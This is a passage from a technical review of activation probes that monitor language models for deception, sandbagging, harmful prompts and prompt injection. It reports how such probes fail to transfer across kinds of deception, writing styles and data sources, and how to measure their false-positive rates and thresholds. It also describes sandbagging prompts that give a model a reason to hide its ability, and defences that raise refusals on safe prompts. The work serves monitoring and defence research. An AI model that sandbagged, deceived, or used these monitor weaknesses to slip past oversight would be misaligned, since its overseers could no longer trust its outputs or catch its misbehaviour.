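*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which supplied both datasets, reported an AUROC of about 0.96 for an attention probe on the same conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio used an 8-billion-parameter model and suggest that size explains the difference, but size seems to account for only a small part of it. When the earlier study compared model sizes directly, its probe scored 0.887 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The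 replication also used a smaller sample of the training data, a relatively later layer and different tokens.

Their deception probes show that a new dataset is not always a hard test. In one test set, AI Liar, the honest and deceptive examples differed only in the system prompt, as in the training pairs, and four of the five probes had AUROCs above 0.95. In the other, Roleplaying, the system prompt stayed the same and the answer changed, and the best probe had an AUROC of only 0.706.

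### Transfer between kinds of deception

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on each of three kinds of deception in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters: false answers given under instruction, lies told while playing a role, and answers that contradicted the model's estimated belief. On new examples of the same kind, AUROC was at least 0.98 in every case. The next table shows how each probe did on the two kinds it was not trained on, for two of the models.

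| Training set | Test set | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Role-play | 0.512 | 0.460 |
| Instructed | Contradicted belief | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Instructed | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Contradicted belief | 0.854 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted belief | Instructed | 0.327 | 0.402 |
| Contradicted belief | Role-play | 0.488 | 0.502 |

When the AUROC is far below 0.5, reversing the probe's scores would raise it, for example from 0.147 to 0.853, but a developer needs labelled examples of the new kind to know that reversal is necessary. Probes trained on role-play could also detect instructed lies, while probes trained on instructed lies were near chance on role-play. The two kinds of deception must therefore share some signal that the probes trained on instructed lies didn't learn to use.

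Kumar attributes the failures to how the activations represent deception, because refitting the 12B and 27B models' probes at the test set's best layer did not raise the average AUROC. The baseline averages in that comparison are 0.711 and 0.602, but the same models averaged 0.575 and 0.418 in the original transfer test. This mismatch weakens the evidence that layer choice did not cause the failures.

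An informal cross-dataset test had a similar result. It used responses from Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems, which had reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for its own probes on a 70-billion-parameter model. The test ran the same responses through five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one of three datasets (role-play, insider trading or sandbagging) and then applied to the other two. The mean AUROC was 0.88–0.91 on new examples from the training dataset and 0.468 over the 30 transfers to a different dataset.

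Transfers from role-play to sandbagging pulled that average down, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. The other 25 transfers averaged 0.52. The role-play examples are free dialogue and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers, so the difference in format may partly explain the low scores. Even the smallest model's probe separated held-out sandbagging examples from honest ones almost perfectly, which also suggests that it relied on a shortcut. Because every response came from the 70-billion-parameter model, the test doesn't show how well probes on the smaller models would detect those models' own lies.

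### Changes of style

Kumar also tested the instructed-deception probes on answers in eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. The AUROC on plain answers was at least 0.993 in every model. The average across the eight styles was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485 for the 27B. Kumar suggests that the larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes more of the surface cues that the probes had learned.

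In a second experiment, Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data and tested on the other four styles. The mean AUROC on those was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse.

For the 27B model, most of the recovery came with the second experiment's change from layer 27 to layer 34. A probe trained only on plain answers had a mean AUROC of 0.485 on the four unseen styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Varied training data raised the layer 34 figure by a further 0.062. Kumar reselected the layer during the style-varied training, so varied data may have helped through the choice of layer as well as through the probe's weights. Sarcasm remained the hardest unseen style, with an AUROC of 0.932.

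A new style is also a limited test of deception, because the labels still came from the same honest and deceptive instructions. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes for the 4B and 27B models detected these examples just as well as real lies. The style-varied probes may simply have become better at detecting that the model has been told to deceive.

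### Why discarding directions can help

Removing some of the information in a probe's training data can make the probe transfer better. Suppose two coordinates separate lies from honest answers in the training set. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The class averages differ by 1.5 on the first coordinate, which reflects deception in general, and by 3 on the second, which reflects something specific to the training scenarios.

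Discriminant analysis sets the weights in proportion to these differences, w = (1.5, 3). On new data where only the first coordinate differs between the classes, the average scores differ by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the standard deviation of the scores is √(1.5² + 3²) = 3.35. The ratio of these two numbers is d′ = 0.67, and the formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) gives the values below.

| Probe | Training scenarios | Second coordinate uninformative | Second coordinate reversed, difference of −1 |
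|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| First coordinate only | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The probe that transfers worse would score higher in a test on the training scenarios. It is hard to know which directions to discard without labelled examples from the new domain.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other datasets, two about concealed insider trading and one about sandbagging. They computed the top 100 principal components of the training activations (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them) and restricted the probe to a few of these components.

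To find out how well such a restriction could work, they used labelled examples from each test dataset to choose components one at a time, always adding the one that raised AUROC most. They still fitted the weights only to role-play data, and measured the result on test examples they had not used to choose components. They needed 8 to 15 components on average.

A second method used no test data. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and described the contrast between them. It then rated from 1 to 10 how well that contrast should carry over to other settings. No component scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

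| AUROC | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For the insider-trading reports, choosing components from their descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows, since (0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) = 0.78. For sandbagging, it closed 25%. On the third dataset, in which the model answers a follow-up question about its trading, the full-activation probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Keeping the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily didn't help. As in the two-coordinate example, the directions that worked best in training often failed to transfer.

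The result comes from one model and one training dataset, and the ordinary probe's score depends on the set-up. Yoo and Skapars's ordinary probe reached an AUROC of 0.606 when transferred from role-play to sandbagging, but the informal cross-dataset test gave 0.157 for the same transfer on the same model. Both studies fitted logistic regression to averaged response activations, though the informal test used a layer about 28% of the way through the model and Yoo and Skapars used one nearly halfway through. A layer that looks as good as its neighbours on familiar data may therefore transfer much worse.

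Removing directions can also lower a probe's accuracy. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified which dataset a prompt came from, hoping the probe would then rely on malicious content. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of injections and fell by 34 on another. Some of the removed directions evidently carried information about attacks as well as the source dataset.

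### Narrow training data or several patterns

If a probe fails on the held-out forms, the training set may have been too narrow to isolate a signal that all the forms share, or the name of the target pattern may cover several patterns that the model represents separately.

The component search is evidence that probes transfer poorly because their training data is narrow. With well-chosen components, a probe fitted only to role-play had nearly the same AUROC on the insider-trading reports as a probe trained on those reports, so the role-play activations contained a signal that carried over. Ying and colleagues found that one probe trained on all their datasets did well on each of them, including the sycophantic lies that the separate probes had missed.

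A probe can succeed after joint training on several forms even if they share no signal. Suppose one kind of lie has activations of (1, 0) and its honest counterparts have (−1, 0), while another kind has (0, 1) and its honest counterparts have (0, −1). A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both kinds correctly, but it would be useless for a third kind that appears only in a third coordinate. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that their general directions are combinations of specific ones. They held out no dataset in the joint experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how such a probe would do on a new kind of lie.

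Ying and colleagues also found direct evidence for separate patterns. After removing the directions that several datasets shared, they could still find directions that classified one dataset accurately and the others at close to chance. The separation also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, which had not yet been trained as assistants, but with only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Natarajan and colleagues also got better results by matching the probe to the type of deception, although several of their types largely shared a direction.

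Some apparent failures come from how the pattern is defined. Ying and colleagues included a dataset in which the model is told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as the lie. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, which is unsurprising because the same sentence gets opposite labels in the two datasets.

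To compare two probes, Ying and colleagues used a measure that takes account of how the test activations vary:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the weight vectors of the probes trained on the original and new datasets, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new dataset's activations. The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new texts. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine similarity between the weight vectors. The measure can show how far two forms share a direction, but computing w_B requires labelled examples of the new form, so the measure can't predict performance on a form that nobody has collected examples of.

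Both explanations seem partly right. Narrow training data probably explain much of the failure across styles and sources, while sycophantic lies look more like a separate pattern in chat models. The obvious remedy for narrow data is more varied examples, although the malicious-prompt probes still lost accuracy on new sources after training on 16 datasets. To detect separate patterns, the developer needs labelled examples of each sub-type, whether for one joint probe or several separate ones.

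## Choosing the clean text for a false-positive test

A probe can flag 3% of one collection of harmless prompts and 42% of another at the same threshold. Its false-positive rate depends on the population of clean text, meaning a set of texts with the same kind of author, topic and format. Readers can't interpret the rate without knowing which population it was measured on.

### Ordinary requests and alarming ones

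Tsatsos used XSTest to train probes for harmful requests on four base models. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, in ten types such as homonyms, figures of speech and definitions, and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same words. The probes had therefore already learned from many safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

For an independent test, Tsatsos assembled 2,474 prompts from two other sources. OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals, provided 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The other 500 were everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, such as a request for three tips on staying healthy. The table gives the percentage of each group that the probes flagged at the default threshold of zero, and the AUROC for distinguishing toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful.

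| Base model | Ordinary instructions | Alarming but harmless | Toxic | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3 | 29 | 67 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 35 | 59 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 42 | 70 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 29 | 81 | 0.840 |

Pooling the 1,819 harmless prompts would give the Qwen2.5-14B probe a false-positive rate of 31%, but the rate would be 5% if only 5% of the harmless prompts were alarming. Both figures are correct for their own mixture, but a reader needs the separate rates for alarming and ordinary prompts to calculate the rate for a different mixture. With ordinary instructions as the negatives, every probe's AUROC was at least 0.944.

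The alarming prompts are unusually hard cases. *OR-Bench* (2024) started with 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, rewrote each five times and kept the versions that an automated moderator judged safe. The hard subset contains only prompts that at least three large models still refused. The 29–42% rate therefore applies to requests that language models already tend to misjudge, and a probe would probably flag fewer of the sensitive but harmless requests that people usually make.

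A higher threshold would remove some of these false alarms, but the probes would then miss many harmful prompts. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

A comparison with text-only classifiers suggests why the probes performed poorly. On XSTest, the best such classifier, which used short character sequences, had an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On OR-Bench, it had an AUROC of 0.640, and the probes scored higher by 0.11, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20, in the order of the table. For the Llama model, the 95% intervals of the probe and the classifier overlap. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

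### The same probe on a successor model

Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by training the base model on 800,000 examples produced with its larger R1 model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors.

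This did little harm to the ranking. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench. If the classes spread equally in every direction and rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation d′ between them, or 82–86% for the distilled models. The probes kept 88–98%. Part of the rotation may have been in directions perpendicular to the weight vector, which can't affect the score.

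The false-positive rate was less stable. The probes flagged 38–68% of the alarming but harmless prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29–42% on the base models. A developer who checked only AUROC after switching models would have missed this difference, so the false-positive rate needs measuring again for each model.

### Two sets of look-alikes, two results

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) fitted difference-of-means probes to five models, using harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. It set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate group of AdvBench requests. On the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, the false-positive rate was between 0 and 1.2%.

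Schwarz then tested the same probes and thresholds on 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar form, but one was for harmful help and the other was for legitimate work. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation shares most of its vocabulary with a request to adapt that program for an attack. The probes flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests and 69–99% of the legitimate ones.

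Both sets consist of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest prompts share alarming words with harmful requests, while Schwarz's legitimate requests also share the topic and much of the task. A developer who had tested these probes only on XSTest would have concluded that such prompts were no problem. However, the probes of Wang, Wei and colleagues flagged many of XSTest's safe questions.

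The harmful request scored higher than its legitimate counterpart in 83–93% of pairs, depending on the model. But a threshold has to work across all pairs, and many legitimate requests scored higher than harmful requests on other topics. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, fitted to the same data, made the opposite error. They flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

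### What an average can hide

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts related to a linear probe. At every layer, HERALD measures how far the last token's activation points in a harmful direction. A small neural network then classifies the prompt from seven features of these measurements, such as how steadily they rise from layer to layer.

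HERALD was tested on seven benchmarks of harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts it left unflagged on four of the benchmarks, and the average over all seven.

| Model | Code (Codex) and maths (GSM8k) | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 97.8 | 94.7 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 97.3 | 93.9 | 98.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 100 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 98.9 |
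| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 97.9 | 95.4 | 98.9 |

The averages are correct and support Mohammad and Bayazıt's statement that HERALD raises false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts. But on Alpaca the false-positive rate is 2.9–6.1%, and for three of the four models it is more than four times the average.

The average gives every benchmark equal weight, and code and maths problems don't look much like harmful requests. The perfect scores may be the relevant ones for a coding assistant, but Alpaca is probably closer to what users type into a general assistant. None of the seven benchmarks is made up of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the average doesn't measure how HERALD performs on those.

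Defences that make a model refuse harmful requests can have the same problem. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two such defences kept the average refusal rate below 1% on science, maths and coding questions, but raised it by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest's safe prompts compared with the undefended model.

### Assembling the clean set

The developer first lists what the monitor will read once deployed. A clean set for a probe then has up to four parts, each with its own false-positive rate.

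| Part | Where it comes from | What its false-positive rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean text | A random sample of real traffic, or the closest public collection | How often users would see false alarms |
| Replies by the monitored model | The model's own answers to ordinary prompts | The same, for a probe that reads the model's output |
| Look-alikes | Harmless texts with the pattern's wording, topic or format, in a separate group for each | Which shared features trigger the probe |
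| Clean twins | The positive test examples with only the pattern removed | Whether the probe detects the pattern or its surroundings |

The last two parts can't estimate the false-positive rate in use, because a developer chooses how many difficult texts they contain. Pooling them with ordinary text would make the overall rate arbitrary. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for Gemini probes, they counted the two kinds of error separately and gave false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times the weight of those on hard look-alikes. Clean twins also need to be new, since twins of the training examples would test whether the probe has memorised those examples.

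A random sample of traffic contains few texts of any rare kind, so the developer also collects strata, which are subsets defined by features such as genre, length, language and author. The overall false-positive rate is the average of the strata's rates, weighted by each stratum's share of clean traffic.

Research on other detectors shows why genre and author matter. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors in a language model by measuring how often the model accepts words that a smaller model drafts for it, and treats a low acceptance rate as a sign of a backdoor. On clean inputs, the average rate was about 0.68 for summaries and 0.83 for maths problems, so a threshold that suits maths could flag many ordinary summaries. Backdoored inputs still had far lower rates on average than clean ones in every genre tested. Backdoors were harder to detect in summaries, with an AUROC of 0.874, because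 the rates for clean summaries were lower and more spread out.

Clean texts from different sources can have the same average score but different false-positive rates. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a detector for watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer adds to a model's output. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of the unwatermarked model's text, the detector flagged 4.7% of human text and 4.1% of text from another family of models. Average scores were near zero for all three sources, but scores varied more for the human text and the other family's text.

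If scores are bell-shaped and the model's own text has a standard deviation of 0.9, a 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold 2.33 × 0.9 = 2.1 above the mean. A source with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.25 exceeds that threshold almost 5% of the time. In the watermark study, the highest-scoring source also differed between watermarked models, so a developer can't test only one "worst" author.

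When testing a probe, the monitored model's own text needs a separate stratum. Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie detectors raised many false alarms on a model's own replies when they were trained on text from other sources. The clean text also needs to be stratified by length because some pooling rules flag long texts more often. Each genre should include both short and long texts so that the effects of genre and length can be separated. There is less direct evidence on language. Mohammad and Bayazıt advise anyone who uses their detector in another language to validate it in that language, since its training data is mostly English. They also warn that it may raise more false alarms for groups of users whose style happened to correlate with harm in the training data.

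Five genres, three lengths, four languages and two kinds of author make 120 combinations, which is usually too many to fill. It is more practical to collect enough texts for each genre, each length and so on, with the other features mixed within each group. Very small groups can reveal a problem but can't reliably measure how common it is. Schwarz's 70 pairs covered ten categories with seven legitimate requests in each, and in four of the five models the probe flagged all seven in at least one category. This is a reason to collect more texts in those categories, but seven requests are too few to conclude that the false-positive rate there is 100%.

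### Keeping training sources out

Clean test texts should come from sources absent from the probe's training set. Removing duplicates isn't enough, because texts from the same source share a style and collection method. Fomin's Llama probe, for example, raised far more false alarms on Enron emails when its training set included none of them.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) show that a test set that shares a source with the training data can understate a probe's false-positive rate on prompts from real users. They trained linear probes on four chat models to detect jailbreaks. The 800 clean training examples included 300 from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of 200 other Dolly prompts. At those thresholds, the probes flagged 12–20% of harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 15–26% of those in WildChat, two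 collections of real user prompts.

Part of the gap probably comes from the shared source, since Dolly prompts received lower scores than real users' prompts. But a filter that used no training examples and measured only how unpredictable the text was flagged 12–17% of the ToxicChat prompts under the same procedure, so real users' prompts seem to differ from curated ones in ways that affect several kinds of detector. Across five detectors and four models, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5% on WildChat. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate on text that resembles the traffic the detector will face.

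Two samples from the same benchmark may also represent different populations. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold for AgentDojo that was meant to keep false positives to 10% produced false alarms in 14 of 75 clean test cases (18.7%). If both samples had come from one population, a rate at least that high would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

Sometimes the developer can't remove a shared source completely. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on one collection and tested it on another, but both drew on WildChat. To see whether this had inflated the results, they selected 412 test prompts that had few word sequences in common with the training data and used unfamiliar attack strategies. For OLMo2-7B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 98.4 to 95.7 on these prompts.

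However, two separate safety classifiers, which according to Mohammad and Bayazıt had no overlap with the training collection, fell by 2.7 and 1.6 points on the same subset. Much of HERALD's drop may therefore have occurred because these prompts were harder. A developer can run the same check in a false-positive test by selecting the clean texts least similar to the training data and including a detector trained on something else as a control.

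### When some of the clean text isn't clean

A collection that a developer treats as clean often contains a few texts with the target pattern. If c is the share of these texts, the measured false-positive rate is

measured rate = (1 − c) × true rate + c × recall

Suppose 0.5% of the supposedly clean texts contain the pattern, and the probe has 90% recall and a true false-positive rate of 0.5%. The measured false-positive rate is then 0.995 × 0.5% + 0.005 × 90% ≈ 0.95%, nearly twice the true rate. In a set of 10,000 texts, the probe flags 45 of the 50 that contain the pattern and about 50 of the 9,950 that don't, so almost half of the apparent false positives are correct detections.

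A developer who knows c and the recall can solve for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − c × recall) / (1 − c)

The recall in this formula is the probe's recall on the mislabelled texts, which may not resemble the positive test examples. If an earlier filter missed these texts because the pattern in them is subtle, the probe may detect a smaller share of them than of the test examples.

Contamination matters most when the true rate is low. OR-Bench's hard prompts are likely to contain some, because an automated moderator labelled them and some of the models that refused them may have been right to. If a tenth of these prompts were really harmful and the Qwen2.5-14B probe flagged 70% of that tenth, as it did with the toxic prompts, its true false-positive rate would be (42% − 7%) / 0.9 ≈ 39% instead of 42%. That would hardly change Tsatsos's finding, but the same contamination would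 make a true rate of 0.5% measure as about 7%.

Automatic labels can easily contain enough errors to distort a measured false-positive rate. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of prompts for image generators, includes prompts that a Gemini model had labelled unsafe. When people checked a random sample of 200, they judged 4.5% of them safe. If 4.5% of the texts in a clean set actually contained the behaviour, a probe with 90% recall would correctly flag most of them, which would add about four percentage points to its measured false-positive rate.

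Filtering the clean set with a similar probe can make the measured false-positive rate too low. If a developer discards everything that probe flags, the discarded texts will include clean ones that the new probe would also have flagged.

### Auditing the flagged texts

At a low false-positive rate, a person can read every text the probe flags. An audit of the clean set has four steps.

1. Score the whole set and collect every flagged text.
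2. Add a random sample of unflagged texts, shuffle them together, and hide the scores and original labels.
3. Ask two people to label each text independently, using the definition of the pattern that guided the training labels, and settle their disagreements before revealing the scores.
4. Remove the flagged texts that have the pattern from both the number flagged and the total. Report the rate before and after.

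In the example with 10,000 texts, the readers would find that 45 of the 95 flagged texts have the pattern. Removing those 45 gives a corrected rate of 50 / 9,955, or 0.50%. The five texts with the pattern that the probe missed remain in the total, but they barely affect the result.

If the readers see only flagged texts, the audit will find texts wrongly counted as false positives, but not texts with the pattern that the probe missed. In the example, the probe would appear to have caught all 45 texts with the pattern when it had caught 45 of 50. The missed texts also make the corrected false-positive rate slightly too low, because they stay in the denominator as if they were clean. This error is larger in a heavily contaminated set. With 10% contamination, 50% recall and a true false-positive rate of 1%, the audited rate would be 0.95%.

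A larger bias can come from the readers. Someone who knows that the probe flagged every text may look for a reason to agree with the probe, especially when the pattern comes in degrees, as machine-like prose does. If the readers wrongly accepted 10 of the 50 false alarms as correct, the corrected rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.4%. Mixing in unflagged texts keeps the readers from assuming that the probe flagged whatever they are reading.

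Checking a sample of unflagged texts will seldom uncover rare errors. In the example, a sample of 300 of the 9,905 unflagged texts would contain an average of 0.15 texts with the pattern. But if 5% of the unflagged texts had the pattern, the sample would contain about 15 of them, which would be enough to reveal serious contamination.

Schwarz's audit covered every text regardless of its score. A language model labelled all 900 requests in four sets of matched pairs, one at a time, without seeing Schwarz's labels or the probes' scores. It agreed with 94.2% of the labels. Dropping the 18 pairs in which it contradicted a label changed the false-positive rates by at most 1.4 percentage points, and a stricter filter that dropped 48 pairs changed them by at most 3.6. Such label errors therefore can't explain false-positive rates of 69–99%, but they could still matter for a probe with a rate near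 1%. The audit may also have missed some errors, because a language model may share some of the labeller's mistakes.

An audit can also distort a comparison between two probes. If the readers check only the texts that the first probe flags, its correct detections no longer count as false alarms, but the second probe's correct detections on other texts still count as false alarms. To compare the two fairly, the readers need to check every text that either probe flags and use the corrected labels for both.

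## Setting the threshold and estimating the rate

A developer who has assembled and checked the clean texts needs one set of them to place the threshold and a separate set to measure the false-positive rate at that threshold. If the developer places the threshold so that 1% of a set scores above it, the false-positive rate on that set is 1% by construction, however poor the probe is.

### Three sets of texts

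The procedure needs two clean sets and one set of positives, none of them used to train the probe.

1. Fix everything else about the probe, including its layer, tokens, pooling rule and weights.
2. Score a clean "threshold set" and place the threshold near the top of its scores.
3. Score a separate clean "rate set" once, count the texts above the threshold, and report the rate with an interval.
4. Score a set of texts that have the target pattern and report the recall at the same threshold.

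If the rate in step 3 is too high and the developer raises the threshold, they have used the rate set to choose the threshold. Measuring the rate again then requires new clean texts.

The rate set can also show that a threshold doesn't carry over to other text. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, one AgentDojo threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 clean scores. It should have given a false-positive rate of about 5%, but it raised false alarms in 18.7% of clean test cases. The problem was not visible from the 100 scores alone.

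### The default threshold of 0.5

The default threshold is a score of zero, or an estimated probability of 0.5. If the probabilities are accurate, this threshold minimises the total number of errors on a mixture of positive and clean texts like the one in training. The share of clean texts that the probe flags can still be high or low, depending on how much the two classes overlap.

If the two classes have equal weight and their scores follow bell curves of equal spread with means d′ standard deviations apart, the default threshold lies halfway between the means. The false-positive rate is then Φ(−d′/2), which is 31% for d′ = 1, 7% for d′ = 3 and 2% for d′ = 4. Reaching 1% at this threshold would require a d′ of 4.65, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.9995. These figures hold only for clean texts that resemble the clean training examples.

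Kale and Vishwanath simulated traffic in which 1% of tool outputs carried an injection. In familiar applications at the default threshold, the standard probe flagged a median of 31.5% of all outputs, and the probe trained on matched negatives flagged a median of 7.4%.

They also set each threshold so that 1% of normal tool outputs scored above it. For tests in new applications, these normal outputs came either from the applications used in training or from the new application. The table gives the median percentage of successful attacks that each detector flagged in new applications.

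| Detector | Threshold from training applications | Threshold from the new application |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80 | 87 |
| Probe with matched negatives | 82 | 74 |
| Text filter with matched negatives | 38 | 87 |

The ranking of the detectors depends on which clean text is used to set the threshold. A threshold set on the training applications can give a false-positive rate well above or below 1% on a new application, so the left column compares detectors at unequal rates. The right column compares more fairly how well they separate attacks from normal traffic. The left column shows the results a developer would get before having any traffic from the new application.

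### How far a threshold can miss its target

Suppose the threshold set contains n clean texts and the developer uses the k-th highest score as the threshold, flagging any later text that scores above it. The true false-positive rate R is the share of the clean population that scores above the threshold. Because the threshold comes from a random sample, R is random too.

Its average follows from symmetry. The n scores divide the number line into n + 1 intervals. If all the texts are independent draws from one population and no two scores are equal, a new clean text is equally likely to land in any of these intervals. Exactly k of them lie above the threshold, so

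expected false-positive rate = k/(n + 1)

The same reasoning gives the spread. For R to be close to some value x, k − 1 of the texts must fall in the top share x of the population, one must fall at its edge, and the other n − k must fall below. The probability density of R is therefore proportional to

x^(k−1) (1 − x)^(n−k)

This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The result holds whatever the shape of the score distribution.

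With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the expected rate is 10/1,001, or 1.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The actual rate lies between 0.48% and 1.70% in 95% of cases and exceeds 1% in 46% of cases. The next table compares three sizes of threshold set.

| Clean texts (n) | Rank of the threshold (k) | Expected rate | 95% range of the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.99% | 0.03–3.6% |
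| 1,000 | 10 | 1.00% | 0.48–1.70% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.00% | 0.81–1.20% |

A developer who wants the false-positive rate to stay below 1%, not just average 1%, has to choose a higher threshold. With 1,000 clean texts, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score gives an expected rate of 0.5% and a 3% chance that the true rate is above 1%. Setting it at the sixth-highest score raises that chance to 7%.

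*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* sets the threshold at the lowest clean score that keeps the false-positive rate within the budget with 95% confidence. No score qualifies if there are too few clean texts. Even with the threshold at the highest of n clean scores, the rate exceeds a budget of α with probability (1 − α)^n, so the rule needs at least 59 clean texts for a budget of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One of the paper's four test settings, a benchmark of browser tasks, had only 23 independent clean cases, so the rule gave no threshold there. The paper doesn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

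### Intervals for the measured rate

The threshold is already fixed when the rate set is scored, so the number of false positives, x, among n independent clean texts follows a binomial distribution. The lower limit of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval is the true rate at which a count of x or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count of x or fewer would have that probability. For 10 false positives in 1,000 texts, the interval is 0.48–1.83%. Narrowing it to about 0.25 percentage points either side of 1% would take roughly 6,100 texts.

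The measured false-positive rate also moves in steps. With 200 clean texts, it can only be a multiple of 0.5%, because it changes only when the threshold crosses another score. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, warns that plotting software draws a sloping line between these steps. No threshold gives the combinations of recall and false-positive rate along that line, and the steps are widest at low false-positive rates. The study instead reports recall at the highest achievable false-positive rate within the allowed limit.

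A probe can have a nonzero false-positive rate even if it produces no false positives in a sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false positives in n texts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no false positives, 300 texts are enough to claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 are enough to claim a rate below 0.1%. One false positive raises the number of texts needed to claim a rate below 1% to about 475, and two raise it to about 630.

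A rate from a few dozen texts therefore supports only very loose claims. In an informal experiment, probes for sandbagging were trained on 32 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair gave the model a reason to hide its ability, for example by warning that its deployment depended on not seeming too capable, and then asked for a simple calculation. The other asked for the same calculation but gave curiosity as the reason. Logistic regression on last-token activations reached 90–96% cross-validated accuracy in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

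On other prompts that gave no reason to sandbag, the false-positive rates were 3.1% for the Mistral model, 21.9% for Gemma and 25.0% for Qwen. These percentages match 1, 7 and 8 false alarms among 32 prompts, the smallest number of prompts that fits all three.

| Model | False alarms | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 | 3.1% | 0.1–16.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7 of 32 | 21.9% | 9.3–40.0% |
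| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 32 | 25.0% | 11.5–43.4% |

With twice as many prompts and the same percentages, the Mistral interval would still reach 10.8%. The counts are some evidence that the Mistral probe raises fewer false alarms than the Qwen probe. If both had the same true rate and the two sets of prompts were independent, a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time. The counts give no reason to rank Gemma above Qwen. Some prompts mentioned sandbagging only to forbid it, and the Gemma and Qwen probes did badly on those, so the rates partly depend on how many such prompts the collection contained.

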